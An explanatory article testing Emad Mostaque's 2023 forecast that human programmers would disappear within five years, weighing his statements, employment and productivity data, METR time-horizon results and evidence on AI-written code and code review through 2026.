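# Emad Mostaque's 2023 prediction that there would be no human programmers within five years

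## What Mostaque said in 2023 and what he meant by programmers

In 2023 Emad Mostaque, then chief executive of the London company Stability AI, said several times that within five years there would be no programmers, the people who write the instructions that computers run. The five years end in 2028. Mostaque is an Oxford-educated mathematician who managed a hedge fund before he co-founded Stability, according to Liron Shapira, who interviewed him on the podcast *Doom Debates*. The company became known for Stable Diffusion, an open-source AI model that turns a written description into an image. Mostaque resigned as chief executive in March 2024, when the company was in financial difficulty, and later founded another AI venture, Intelligent Internet.

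When Mostaque first made the prediction, ChatGPT was less than four months old. Programmers who used AI at work mostly used coding assistants such as GitHub Copilot, which suggest lines of code as a person types. He predicted that software of this general kind would soon make human programmers unnecessary. How bold that prediction was depends on what he meant by a programmer, and he was not consistent about this.

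### The statements of March to July 2023

The most exact wording of the prediction comes from a Goldman Sachs write-up of a conversation between Mostaque and Eric Sheridan, the bank's senior US internet analyst, at its 2023 Disruptive Technology Symposium in London. Mostaque had been talking about how well language models write code, and had mentioned AI's share of new code on the hosting site GitHub and ChatGPT's result on a Google engineering exam. He then said, "There's no programmers in five years," and attached no condition to it. Yet in the same conversation he described AI more modestly, comparing it to "a really talented intern with a bad memory" that might be promoted to analyst or associate once somebody fixed the memory.

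The write-up does not give the day of the talk. A podcast that Goldman Sachs recorded at the same symposium, *How Europe’s tech startups are continuing to innovate in the current market* (2023), is dated 22 March 2023, so Mostaque probably spoke on or around that day. His remark was public by 1 April, when Agarwal (2023) summarised it for the news app Inshorts in *AI will replace programmers in 5 years*.

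Mostaque may have first made the prediction two days before the London podcast recording, at a summit in Los Angeles held by Abundance360, a membership scheme for founders, executives and investors run by the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis. The schedule from Abundance360 (2023) lists a half-hour session with him on the afternoon of 20 March, titled "The End of the World as You Know it". On 29 June, Diamandis released an interview with him as a 32-minute podcast episode, Moonshots with Peter Diamandis' *Why AI Matters w/ Emad Mostaque* (2023). A written summary of that episode, *Why AI Matters And How To Deal With The Coming Change*, places the recording at the summit and the remark about programmers some thirteen minutes in. The session and the episode are very likely the same conversation, since their lengths also match.

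News outlets still treated the prediction as new. DailyAI (2023) called the interview recent and quoted Mostaque as saying "There will be no programmers in five years". Counting the five years from the podcast's release, as does the episode summary, which dates the forecast from mid-2023, puts the deadline about three months too late.

The wording also shifted as other people repeated it. In London Mostaque said there would be no programmers. In Agarwal's version AI would replace them, and in the episode summary nobody would need them. These claims differ because an employer can keep programmers it doesn't need, and programmers can move to other work if AI takes over their coding. DailyAI understood the interview in this last sense, as a description of creative people freed from the drudgery of writing code rather than a warning. Mostaque's advice to parents in the same interview fits that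 reading, since he suggested teaching children to ask great questions instead of teaching them Python.

In May he sounded even more relaxed about jobs. Fortune (2023) reported on a BBC interview in which Mostaque said that AI might, at worst, end up controlling humanity. City AM's *AI will have ‘bigger economic impact’ than Industrial Revolution, expert predicts* reports remarks on jobs that appear to come from the same interview. He called the threat to people's work serious, but pointed out that phones now take superb pictures and "there's still more photographers employed than ever". He added that AI makes people more productive by making many tasks easier. This is hard to reconcile with his London remark, because if programmers are like photographers, better tools would increase the number employed rather than reduce it to zero.

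The last statement in the series came in July 2023, on a call with analysts at the Swiss bank UBS. Mostaque repeated that there would be "no more programmers" in five years, but added that he meant coders in the traditional sense. He argued that people have no reason to write code when a computer writes it better. He listed parts of programming, including finding bugs, unit testing (checking small pieces of a program one at a time) and coming up with ideas, and said that AI could do all of it "just better". But he said the AI "won't be doing it automatically" and would take the form of "co-pilots", assistants that work beside a person.

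He then drew a much weaker conclusion than the slogan: "That means less people are needed for classical programming." Whether the same people would be in demand for other things "is the question", he said, and the answer would differ from one field to another.

No Twitter (now X) post by Mostaque containing the prediction has surfaced. The record consists of spoken remarks to investors, founders and bank analysts, and as the head of a young AI company he had good reason to make those remarks memorable. His July explanation, where he had to say what he meant, therefore deserves more weight than the one-liner, though his incentive to be memorable does not make the forecast wrong.

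### India and France

On the same call, Mostaque also predicted that outsourced coders in India "up to level three" would be "gone in the next year or two", "whereas in France, you'll never fire ...". The call was in July 2023, so the deadline was July 2025 at the latest. He did not define level three, but he probably meant the entry level on Google's ladder for engineers, since he also likened the models to "really talented grads" on the call.

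He gave two reasons for singling out India. The first was that work done at a computer, where "no one ever sees you", is the easiest to automate, and a coder on another continent does exactly that kind of work. The second was that countries with strong legal protection for employees, such as France, would be less affected.

If no French company will ever fire a developer, as Mostaque said in his comparison, then France will still have developers in 2028, and his prediction, taken literally, is wrong. He was conceding that what AI can do does not alone determine whom companies employ, and that a government can keep developers in their jobs for years after AI can do the work.

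### Two readings and two occupations

On the *literal reading*, which follows the London sentence, the prediction is that nobody will have a job making software by 2028. On the *narrow reading*, which follows the July qualification, it is that nobody will have a job that consists mainly of writing code by hand. People might still earn a living by deciding what a program should do, having AI write it and checking the result.

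The narrow reading is fairer to test because it is the only one Mostaque explained. It is still a strong claim because it keeps the word "no", which he repeated on the same call where he qualified it. A forecast of only "less people" for classical programming would be true if one programmer in ten changed jobs, and almost nobody in 2023 would have disputed it.

Employment statistics do not neatly settle the matter, because they define programmers differently. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics separates computer programmers from software developers. Computer programmers (code 15-1251) write, modify and test code, typically to someone else's specifications. Software developers (code 15-1252) work out what users need and design and maintain the software, often writing code too. Computer programming is a small and shrinking occupation, with far fewer workers than software development.

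A defender of Mostaque's prediction can therefore cite computer programmers, whose numbers could fall steeply even as the software industry as a whole kept hiring, while a critic can cite software developers. His phrase "classical programming" sounds more like the work of computer programmers, but the prediction, read literally, clearly covers both groups.

Neither count matches the narrow reading, however. A software developer who spends most of the week typing code is a programmer in Mostaque's traditional sense, whatever the bureau calls the job. A computer programmer who now gives each task to a coding agent and only reviews the result is no longer a programmer in that sense, even if still employed as one. (A coding agent is an AI system that takes a task in words, edits the files, runs the tests and returns finished code.) If the employer then changes the job description to match, the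 bureau may start counting that person as a software developer, which would lower the official number of programmers by one even though nobody had lost a job.

American figures also leave out the two countries he named. A test of the India forecast needs Indian data.

### When the five years end

| Occasion | Spoken | Public | Five years from the spoken date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abundance360 summit, Los Angeles | 20 March 2023, by the schedule | 29 June 2023 | 20 March 2028 |
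| Goldman Sachs symposium, London | About 22 March 2023 | By 1 April 2023 | About 22 March 2028 |
| UBS analysts' call | July 2023 | July 2023 | July 2028 |

The earliest deadline for the prediction is 20 March 2028, and counting from the podcast's release would move it to 29 June. July 2028 is the better deadline because it is five years after the only version in which Mostaque explained what he meant. Five years is a round number, so the four months between March and July shouldn't decide whether he was right.

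### What he has said since

Mostaque's remarks about jobs after he left Stability mostly fit the narrow reading. In August 2024 he returned to Diamandis's podcast. According to a summary of the episode, *Humanoid Robots, the Job Market & Mass Automation* (2024), he expected entry-level and outsourced jobs to go first, while mid-level workers would multiply their output with AI. He distinguished the "cook", who carries out a routine, from the "chef", who supplies the creative strategy, and expected AI to replace the cooks. By that distinction, AI would replace programmers who write code to somebody else's specification, but not the people who decide what to build.

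Mostaque discussed Indian programmers again in February 2025. Business Today's *‘AI is better than any Indian programmer…’* (2025) quotes him from the same podcast: "AI is better than any Indian programmer that's outsourced right now." He predicted that business process outsourcing, in which companies send back-office work to outside firms, often abroad, would face "complete destruction" within the year. He said working in person would protect people for the time being because "anything remote will be the first to go". His reasoning was the same as in July 2023, when he had predicted that junior outsourced coders would lose their jobs. But he now claimed that AI was already better than all outsourced Indian programmers, with five months left before his original deadline.

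By that autumn his view of how people would work with AI had changed as well. In The Cognitive Revolution's *The Machines Are Taking Our Jobs*, an interview from about September 2025, he said he had left Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build a website for his textbook, and that it had been running for three hours. "Just set it and forget it," he said. An agent used this way is no longer a co-pilot. Two years earlier he had told the UBS analysts that AI would not do the work automatically, but now he was pleased that it did. If he is right about what such agents can do, the person working with the AI, whose role made the July version of his prediction milder than the London one, has less to do than he supposed then.

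Around the same time, Mostaque became associated with a new deadline of a thousand days. It comes from his book *The Last Economy*, published in August 2025, and interviewers have described it in different ways. Tom Bilyeu, in The Singju Post's transcript *Why GDP & Capitalism Is Obsolete in an AI World* (2025), presented it as Mostaque's claim that within a thousand days AI would replace a startling number of workers and make the structure of the economy obsolete. Two other hosts described it as a deadline for deciding how to respond to AI rather than for job losses. One, in a November 2025 transcript from The Singju Post, took the thousand days to be the time left for making essential decisions about the technology, and the host of The Cognitive Revolution spoke of a thousand days to find good answers.

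In a clip that opens an interview released on 9 July 2026, Mostaque says, "A thousand days for your job to be economically irrelevant" (transcript, *AI Will END Democracy, And We Aren’t Going To Stop it*, 2026). He was speaking of jobs in general, and a worker whose job is economically irrelevant can still keep it and draw a salary, as a French developer whom nobody will fire could.

A thousand days from August 2025 end in April or May 2028, inside the window of the programmer prediction, so the two forecasts could be read as one, widened from coders to everybody. A thousand days from July 2026 end in April 2029, after that window closes. Either he was still counting from the book, or the deadline gets later as he repeats it.

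No later comment by Mostaque on the 2023 prediction itself has surfaced. In the July 2026 interview, he put artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across the whole range of mental work, three to four years away, which is 2029 at the earliest. Together, the two predictions imply that human programmers will disappear before machines reach that level. He seems comfortable with that order. "I don't really care about general intelligence," he told The Cognitive Revolution in 2025. He thought the AI that would change the economy was AI that could follow instructions, as cooks do.

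## Mostaque's reasons and the objections to them

Mostaque never set out a full argument for his 2023 prediction, but he gave his reasons in passing at the London symposium and on the UBS call. They were roughly that language models can already do the tasks that make up programming, that their worst defect is a poor memory, which engineers can fix, and that nobody will go on writing code that a computer writes better. He also made one claim about the code on GitHub, which was almost certainly false, and another about a hiring test at Google, which was much less impressive than it sounded.

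### The case for the prediction

In early 2023 ChatGPT could take in only a few thousand words at a time and carried nothing over from one conversation to the next. A commercial program can run to millions of lines, and experienced programmers are valuable partly because they remember how the parts fit together and why they were built that way. The comparison with a talented intern who has a bad memory therefore matters. If only memory kept AI out of senior work, the remaining obstacle was an engineering problem, and five years was a long time to solve it. Thomas Dohmke, then GitHub's CEO, did not expect AI to replace developers, but he agreed about the memory. In Freethink's *GitHub CEO says Copilot will write 80% of code “sooner than later”*, he predicted that coding assistants would probably be able to draw on a project's whole folder of code.

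Mostaque's second reason was his list of programming tasks that AI did "just better", but he offered no measurements. *Sea Change in Software Development* (Dohmke, Iansiti and Richards, 2023) analysed 934,533 users of GitHub Copilot and found that they accepted nearly 30% of its suggestions. A rejected suggestion isn't always a bad one, since Copilot offers them continually as people type, but people would accept more suggestions from a tool that was better than they are. His list also left out parts of the job, such as finding out what a customer wants and taking responsibility when the program fails.

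The third reason has a historical precedent. Programmers once wrote machine instructions by hand, but hardly any do now because compilers (programs that translate a readable programming language into those instructions) do it for them. If AI does the same for today's languages, writing code by hand could become just as rare. But compilers did not put programmers out of work, so the precedent supports the narrow reading of Mostaque's prediction and counts against the literal one.

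Matt Welsh, a former Harvard professor of computer science who had co-founded an AI startup called Fixie, made a similar prediction in "The End of Programming", an essay published in January 2023. According to Communications of the ACM's *Catching the Vibe of Vibe Coding*, Welsh compared programmers to dinosaurs waiting for the meteor, and expected AI systems that people train, rather than program, to write most software. He wrote of changes over ten to thirty years, a longer period than Mostaque's five. In *Large language models and the end of programming*, the slides for a talk that May, Welsh (2023) added that people are bad at writing, maintaining and understanding programs, and that fifty years of research on programming languages had not helped. On that view, AI doesn't have to be very good to replace programmers. In The New York Times, the columnist Farhad Manjoo asked why people should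 have to learn the "maddeningly precise secret languages" of machines when the machines could learn ours.

### The claim that AI wrote 41% of new code on GitHub

Mostaque told his audience at Goldman Sachs that AI was generating 41% of all new code on GitHub. GitHub had published figures of about this size, but they covered only Copilot users. It reported that Copilot generated an average of 27% of the code in its users' files when it launched for individuals in June 2022, and 46% by February 2023, when the figure for Java was 61%. Dohmke told Freethink that the company tracked how often customers pressed tab to accept a suggestion, and how much of the code came from Copilot "in those files where it's enabled".

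For AI to have written 41% of all new code at that rate, Copilot users would have had to write 89% of it (0.41 / 0.46). There were far too few of them for that. In February 2023 GitHub counted "more than one million people" who had used Copilot, and the count was still only somewhat over a million that summer, according to ITPro's *GitHub: 30% of Copilot coding suggestions are accepted*. GitHub had more than 100 million developers in all, so only about one in a hundred had used Copilot. To produce 89% of the code, each of them would have had to write about 800 times as much as each other developer. Many GitHub accounts are surely dormant, but even if nine in ten were, each Copilot user would still have had to write more than 70 times as much as each other active developer.

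GitHub's figure left out code that programmers pasted in from ChatGPT, but that omission does not justify the claim. If Copilot users wrote about as much code as other people, Copilot produced roughly half of one percent of new code. For the claim to be true, the newly released ChatGPT would have had to supply another forty percent.

No source for the 41% has surfaced. The nearest match came two weeks before Mostaque spoke in London, when Scott Guthrie, who ran Microsoft's cloud and AI business, told investors that 40% of the code Copilot's users were checking in was "AI-generated and unmodified" (Microsoft's transcript, *Morgan Stanley TMT Conference*, 2023). Dohmke also said "up to 40%", in NBC Connecticut's *Microsoft's GitHub Copilot AI Is Making Rapid Progress*. Mostaque most likely remembered a figure like these and forgot that it covered only Copilot users. The mistake was easy to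 make, because GitHub itself credited Copilot with "up to 46% of all code" in a chart caption. News outlets then spread the mistake. The Decoder's *In five years, there will be no programmers left*, for example, reported the 41% as Mostaque's claim without checking it.

Mostaque was right that AI's share of code was rising. Copilot's share of its users' code rose by 19 percentage points in eight months, and Dohmke expected it to reach 80% within five years, about the same period as in Mostaque's prediction. The AI-written share of code in general rose more slowly. *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) estimated that AI wrote about 30% of Python functions by American GitHub users at the end of 2024. Dohmke did not think that even 80% would put developers out of work, and expected them to have more time for the other 20%.

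### The Google interview

Mostaque also said that ChatGPT could pass Google's exam for a high-level software engineer. He was almost certainly referring to an internal Google document that CNBC described in its early 2023 article *Google is asking employees to test potential ChatGPT competitors*. Google's staff were comparing ChatGPT with LaMDA, the company's own language model, and one of them wrote, "Amazingly ChatGPT gets hired at L3 when interviewed for a coding position." L3 is the entry level, where new graduates start. Goldman's writer may have garbled "level three", since "high-level" appears in the bank's paraphrase and not in a direct quotation. By July, Mostaque himself was talking about "level three programmers".

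Passing the interview is also much easier than doing the job. Coding interviews mostly use short, self-contained problems, and versions of many of them are online, so a model could have learned the answers in training. Employers use these problems because people who can solve them can usually learn the rest of the work. Nobody had shown that this was true of chatbots, and there was good reason to doubt it for one that forgot each conversation when it ended.

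Google's staff also asked both chatbots whether AI would replace programmers. Both answered no, but their answers are little evidence either way.

Still, ChatGPT was a general-purpose chatbot rather than a specialised coding tool, so Mostaque was right to find it remarkable that it got through. The result gives some support to his forecast about junior outsourced coders, but much less to a forecast about everyone who makes software.

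### Replies from programmers and outsourcing firms

When Mostaque's UBS remarks reached Slashdot, a news and discussion site popular with programmers, some readers questioned his motives. In the comments on Slashdot's *Most Outsourced Coders In India Will Be Gone In 2 Years*, ArmoredDragon suspected him of "trying to drive hype around his business to get VC funding". Another commenter joked that the chief executive of Stability AI would himself be gone within two years, and Mostaque left the post eight months later.

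Mostaque had a commercial interest in the prediction, but so did most of the people who publicly disagreed with him. GitHub sells Copilot to developers and would lose those customers if there were no developers, and outsourcing firms charge for programmers' work. In *A top AI expert says most outsourced coders in India…*, Teo presented Dohmke as an opposing voice, quoting his remark from the year before that an AI assistant is much more attractive than stacks of books. The remark gives developers a reason to buy Copilot but doesn't address Mostaque's forecast.

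A better objection is that programmers spend much of their time on work other than writing code. Loukides (2023), in *Fearing the Wrong Thing*, put writing code at about 20% of a programmer's time and concluded that AI would replace few programmers. Dohmke put it at two to four hours a day, with the rest spent on things like meetings and crash reports. If coding takes up a share s of the working day, then even if AI cut coding time to zero, a programmer could do at most 1 / (1 − s) times as much work, because everything else would take as long as before. The limit is 1.25 times on Loukides's figure and, for an eight-hour day, between 1.33 and 2 times on Dohmke's.

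The tools of 2023 fell well short of that limit. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng et al., 2023) reports a controlled experiment in which developers with Copilot built a simple web server in 55.8% less time than those without it. They worked 2.3 times as fast, but on only one task. If Copilot sped up all coding by that much, developers who spent Dohmke's two to four hours of coding a day would get 16% to 39% more work done. Dohmke himself estimated 20% to 25% for startups.

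Mostaque could fairly reply that he never meant only typing code, since his July list included testing and ideas. The disagreement is then about which tasks AI will be unable to do. One Slashdot commenter, Jeremi, thought the hard parts of the job were designing a coherent program and testing it until it was reliable. He could see AI helping with testing but was unsure about design, which fairly reflected what people knew in July 2023.

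Other critics pointed out that similar promises had been made before. Joe McKendrick, an analyst whose answer to Welsh appears in Slashdot's *Analyst Mocks the Idea That It's 'The End of Programming' Again*, listed earlier tools and methods that were supposed to automate programming or let ordinary users do it. Commenters made the same point against Mostaque, going back to the early languages FORTRAN and COBOL. This history is a good reason for caution, but perhaps a weaker one than it seems. Those tools all still required somebody to specify exactly what the program should do, whereas a language model can work from a vague request and fill in the gaps.

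Leaders of India's outsourcing industry were already arguing against fears of job losses before Mostaque made his forecast. In February 2023 Milind Lakkad, head of personnel at Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), the country's largest IT services firm, predicted in Outlook Business' *ChatGPT And Other Generative AI Platforms Will Be A Co-Worker* that AI would be a "co-worker" and would need time to understand a customer's context. Mostaque similarly compared AI to a forgetful intern but drew the opposite conclusion. In March Business Today (2023) quoted Narayana Murthy, a co-founder of Infosys, who called the fear of losing jobs to new technology an old one that people should resist, and CP Gurnani, then chief executive of Tech Mahindra, who credited generative AI with creating jobs. After the forecast, Merchant's *From Doom to Boom* responded to Mostaque directly and compared his prediction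 to the alarms of the Industrial Revolution.

In December the industry's leaders were still as confident as before. In Reuters' *AI can create more jobs than it potentially eliminates* (2023), Gurnani predicted that "The market will expand", and the article quotes Murthy as having said that coders losing jobs to such tools would "never happen". But Infosys had announced in October that it would not recruit on campuses in the near term, and Wipro, another large outsourcer, was holding off until it had hired the graduates to whom it had already made offers. Neither decision shows that AI was the cause, but few graduates were being hired despite the leaders' optimism.

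The best defence of the India forecast came from a Slashdot commenter, Tony Isaac, who observed that clients have to tell outsourced developers in great detail what to code. He expected AI to follow such instructions equally well. If so, these developers were doing the part of programming that AI was most likely to take over first. But they were not "gone" two years later. TCS has cut its workforce by a little more than 5% since June 2023, according to Deccan Herald, and its 2025 layoffs fell mostly on middle and senior staff, according to PTI's *Tech industry at an inflection point workforce rationalisation expected in near term* (2025). In a passage from The Economist quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Some more slow take-off, driven by start-ups* (2026), outsourcing executives claim that clients who try AI on old systems often end up hiring as many coders as before.

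### The demand objection

Gurnani's remark about the market summarizes an argument that would apply even if AI made programmers far more productive. When software gets cheaper, people buy more of it, and somebody has to make the extra software. Arvind Krishna, the chief executive of IBM, had this in mind when he complained that "People mistake productivity with job displacement", as reported by Confino (2023), in *IBM’s CEO says ‘the first thing you can automate…’*. Mostaque had made the same argument in May 2023, when he pointed out that there were more photographers than ever.

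Whether the number of programming jobs grows or shrinks depends on the *elasticity of demand*, which measures how much more software people buy when its price falls. Suppose AI multiplies each programmer's output by A, and the price of software falls to 1/A of what it was. With an elasticity of e, customers then buy A^e times as much software. Each programmer makes A times as much, so the number of programmers changes by a factor of A^e / A, or A^(e − 1).

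| Output per programmer multiplied by | Jobs if e = 0.5 | Jobs if e = 1 | Jobs if e = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.58 times as many | No change | 1.73 times as many |
| 10 | 0.32 times as many | No change | 3.16 times as many |
| 100 | 0.10 times as many | No change | 10 times as many |

Tripling productivity therefore removes 42% of the jobs if e is 0.5, and adds 73% if e is 1.5. Nobody in 2023 knew which value was closer to the truth. Guthrie, who was selling Copilot, thought companies were short of engineers and would gladly take "55% more developers overnight". Dohmke and colleagues pointed to history. While programming tools kept improving, the number of Americans in computer and mathematical occupations rose from 2.62 million in 1999 to 4.65 million in 2021, and their median pay rose faster than inflation. But smartphones and cloud computing also spread in those years, so the growth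 in jobs is weak evidence of how buyers respond to price alone.

More recent events suggest that demand for code, at least, is large. Daring Fireball's *Commits on GitHub Are Up 14× Year-Over-Year* (2026) argues that the revolutionary part of AI coding is the software nobody would otherwise have written.

That does not guarantee work for programmers. The formula assumes that programmers make the extra software, but customers may increasingly use AI to make it themselves. Dohmke and colleagues welcomed this possibility, hoping that AI would let people from non-technical backgrounds build software. If that happened, the amount of software could rise steeply while the number of programmers fell. The formula also assumes that the price of software falls as fast as productivity rises. If software companies keep part of the saving as profit, customers will buy less software, and there will be fewer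 jobs, than the formula predicts.

Mostaque's literal claim is harder to defend, because A^(e − 1) is greater than zero for every finite A. Even if customers bought no extra software (e = 0), a hundredfold rise in productivity would leave one programmer in a hundred. For the number to reach zero, AI would have to take over every task that people still do in making software. A programmer who must spend one hour of a forty-hour week on something AI can't do can become at most forty times as productive, which at e = 0.5 would still leave about 16% of the jobs.

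Mostaque could still be right on the narrow reading, which concerns only "classical programming". If people in those jobs spend that remaining hour talking to customers or checking what the AI has written, they no longer write code by hand, however many of them there are.

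## Whether AI can do the whole job

Making software involves deciding what to build, writing the code, checking it and taking responsibility when it fails. By late 2026, at companies that used AI heavily, it wrote most of the code and did much of the checking. There is much weaker evidence that AI can decide what is worth building, and people are still responsible for what it produces.

### From suggesting lines to finishing tasks

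Programmers who used a coding assistant in 2023 still had to run the program, read the error messages and work out which other files to change. Even so, the assistants helped moderately. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) combined three field trials, at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, which gave an assistant to a random subset of 4,867 developers. Those who used it completed 26% more tasks, though the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 46% (the standard error was about 10 points).

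Interactive agents came next. They find and edit the relevant files while the developer watches and corrects them. Later agents can also work alone. They search the project and plan before editing, and when a test fails, they read the error and try again. When the tests pass, they submit a *pull request*, a proposed change that colleagues can review before it becomes part of the program. Running tests lets these agents fix many of their own mistakes, at least those the tests catch.

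By October 2026, an AI model had worked on a large program at Google overnight without supervision. *Optimizing a 200,000-line Python codebase overnight with Gemini 4 Argon* (Weale, Yang and Biernat, 2026) describes leaving Google's model alone for 11 hours to find what made a project of nearly 800 source files slow. The team kept two of its optimisations, which cut one preparation step by about 40% in long sessions, and rejected four others in review. Google published the story to promote the model, so the task probably suited it. Even so, this kind of work requires keeping track of how a whole program fits together. The forgetful intern in Mostaque's comparison could not have done that, so he was right that engineers could do a lot about the memory problem.

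### How long a task AI can complete

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's *50% time horizon* as the task length at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. To estimate this, METR gives the model tasks of many lengths, mostly in software, and fits a curve to the results. In its simplest form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t is 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b), where h is the horizon and b sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer.

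| Model | Added to METR's results | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | April 2025 | 50 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | Nearly 2 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | About 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |

The two earliest values come from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, emptysqua.re's review of METR's original paper. The two latest come from Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. METR's paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Projecting that rate back from Claude 3.7 Sonnet suggests that the best model at the time of Mostaque's London talk could manage tasks of about five minutes. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6, the horizon doubled about every three months.

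The recent time horizon estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more; the rest were estimates. The trend is more reliable than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, although a systematic error could more than double or halve the horizons.

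Some doublings of the time horizon are easier than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and found that those taking people from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. A model could therefore move quickly from short tasks to half-hour ones without becoming much more capable. This makes the progress before 2025 look somewhat less impressive, but it doesn't account for the rise from 50 minutes to 12 hours.

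In May 2026 METR warned that its tasks could no longer reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. It then added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented the new results in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still growing exponentially.

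A model with a 12-hour horizon cannot necessarily do a day and a half of a programmer's work. METR bases the horizon on how long a task would take a new hire or freelancer who has never seen the project, and experienced programmers are faster on software they know. Most of METR's original tasks also had clear instructions and could be scored automatically. When METR judged the work as a whole instead, the models did substantially worse.

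### How much of the code AI writes

Google has published the longest series of figures. According to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code*, AI generated 25% of Google's new code in October 2024, 50% by autumn 2025 and 75% in 2026, and engineers reviewed it. But Google has not explained what it counts, as Particle News' *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code* points out. It might count lines, accepted suggestions or whole changes.

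Boris Cherny, who created the coding agent Claude Code at Anthropic, says AI writes 100% of his code. "I have not edited a single line by hand since November," he said in *'It's going to be painful for a lot of people'* (Munis, 2026). Few people are better placed to get good results from the tool, and his employer sells it, so his experience shows what is possible rather than what is usual. He also still checks the code, because he doesn't think "we're at the point where you can be totally hands-off". On the narrow reading of Mostaque's prediction, Cherny no longer counted as a programmer, although he was still employed.

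The share of pull requests involving AI varies widely. The software company studied in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* by He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored by April 2026. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports traces of AI in only 17% of pull requests across 224 organisations with AI projects. This figure is a minimum, because developers can paste in AI-written code without leaving a trace.

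These shares measure who typed the code, which matters for the narrow reading. The literal reading depends more on how often AI can make a change without help. In October 2026, Decrypt reported in "Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet" that about 88% of code changes at Google still needed a human to steer or contribute, which leaves only about 12% that AI made without such help. This is compatible with the 75% figure, since an agent can write every line of a change while an engineer steers it.

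### More code, and somewhat more software

Researchers followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to double their completed pull requests within a year, and gave them AI tools without spending limits. Output per active developer rose from about 21 pull requests a month to 44.

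AI probably caused only part of that rise. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of colleagues in the same months. Their preferred estimate was that AI increased output by 46%. Two other methods gave smaller estimates, one of them statistically indistinguishable from zero, though the researchers argue that these methods understate a benefit that grows with practice. Developers do not seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pull requests, because the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61.

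The increase was also larger in newer code. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects started since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, where the effect could have been due to chance. Many programmers maintain old systems, so this is a problem for any forecast about all programmers. According to He and colleagues, the company is a favourable case and its results are closer to an upper bound than an average.

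Still, the results are much better than those of METR's 2025 randomised trial, in which experienced open-source developers were 19% slower with AI. The trial predates Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which many developers considered a large advance, so it is now mainly of historical interest.

More pull requests don't necessarily mean more finished software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers who had not. Coding assistants raised the number of commits, the batches of changes that developers save as they work, by 40%. Adding interactive agents brought the increase to 140%, and autonomous agents brought it to 180%. But developers started only 50% more projects and put out only 30% more releases, according to MIT Sloan. IT Brew reports that interactive agents raised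 lines of code by 741% but releases by only 20%.

Demirer and colleagues blame human bottlenecks. They estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that extra work by AI is a poor replacement for missing work by people. In a simple version of the standard formula, output is (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3), where A is AI's work, H is people's work and both start at 1. The exponent follows from the 0.25, while the equal weights are only an illustration. If people's work stays the same, multiplying AI's work by ten raises output by about 26%, and multiplying it by a million still raises output by only about 26%.

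The formula, however, assumes that people still do the reviewing and releasing, as they did when the researchers collected their data. If AI learned to do that work too, the limit would no longer apply. The researchers also found that the number of new apps rose moderately across four app marketplaces, but people did not use apps any more than before. This points to a different kind of bottleneck, because faster reviews would not increase use if developers were building things that few people wanted.

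### Who checks the code

Reviewing is the bottleneck that programmers complain about most. Boonstra (2026), an engineer at Google, wrote in April that the slow part of the work had moved from writing code to reviewing and integrating it. In *Google Employees Internally Share Memes About How Its AI Sucks*, one of her colleagues told 404 Media that "everything else has become the bottleneck", including tests, build times and human review. Of the 239 people surveyed for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8% said they had more pull requests to review after AI-written ones became common.

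The company that He and colleagues studied dealt with this mostly by having AI review the code too. The share of pull requests that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. People also reviewed less thoroughly. The share of pull requests that a human reviewer commented on fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share that people approved without comment stayed at around half.

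Code quality did not visibly decline. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, although reversals per developer rose by about 40% because there were more changes. This is encouraging, but developers usually reverse a change when something breaks soon afterwards. A security hole or a design that is hard to maintain can go unnoticed for years.

AI has therefore taken over part of the checking, and people may have stopped doing another part. *Comprehension Audits* found that by June 2026, human reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early 2024 rate on pull requests made with AI, and to 46% on the rest. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests people wrote with AI in open-source projects closed without any explicit review. Reviewers who wrote nothing may still have read the code carefully, but it's hard to believe that most did, given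 how much more of it there was.

### Deciding what to build and answering for it

AI companies train models to code partly by trial and error, rewarding attempts that pass a test. This works less well when success is vague or slow to appear, as when someone chooses which product to build. Newsroom America, summarising MIT Technology Review, describes a new METR task requiring this kind of judgement, in which models had to design tests of AI systems. METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful. Deciding what a payroll program should do is a different problem, and perhaps an easier one, so the result is only indirect evidence about ordinary software.

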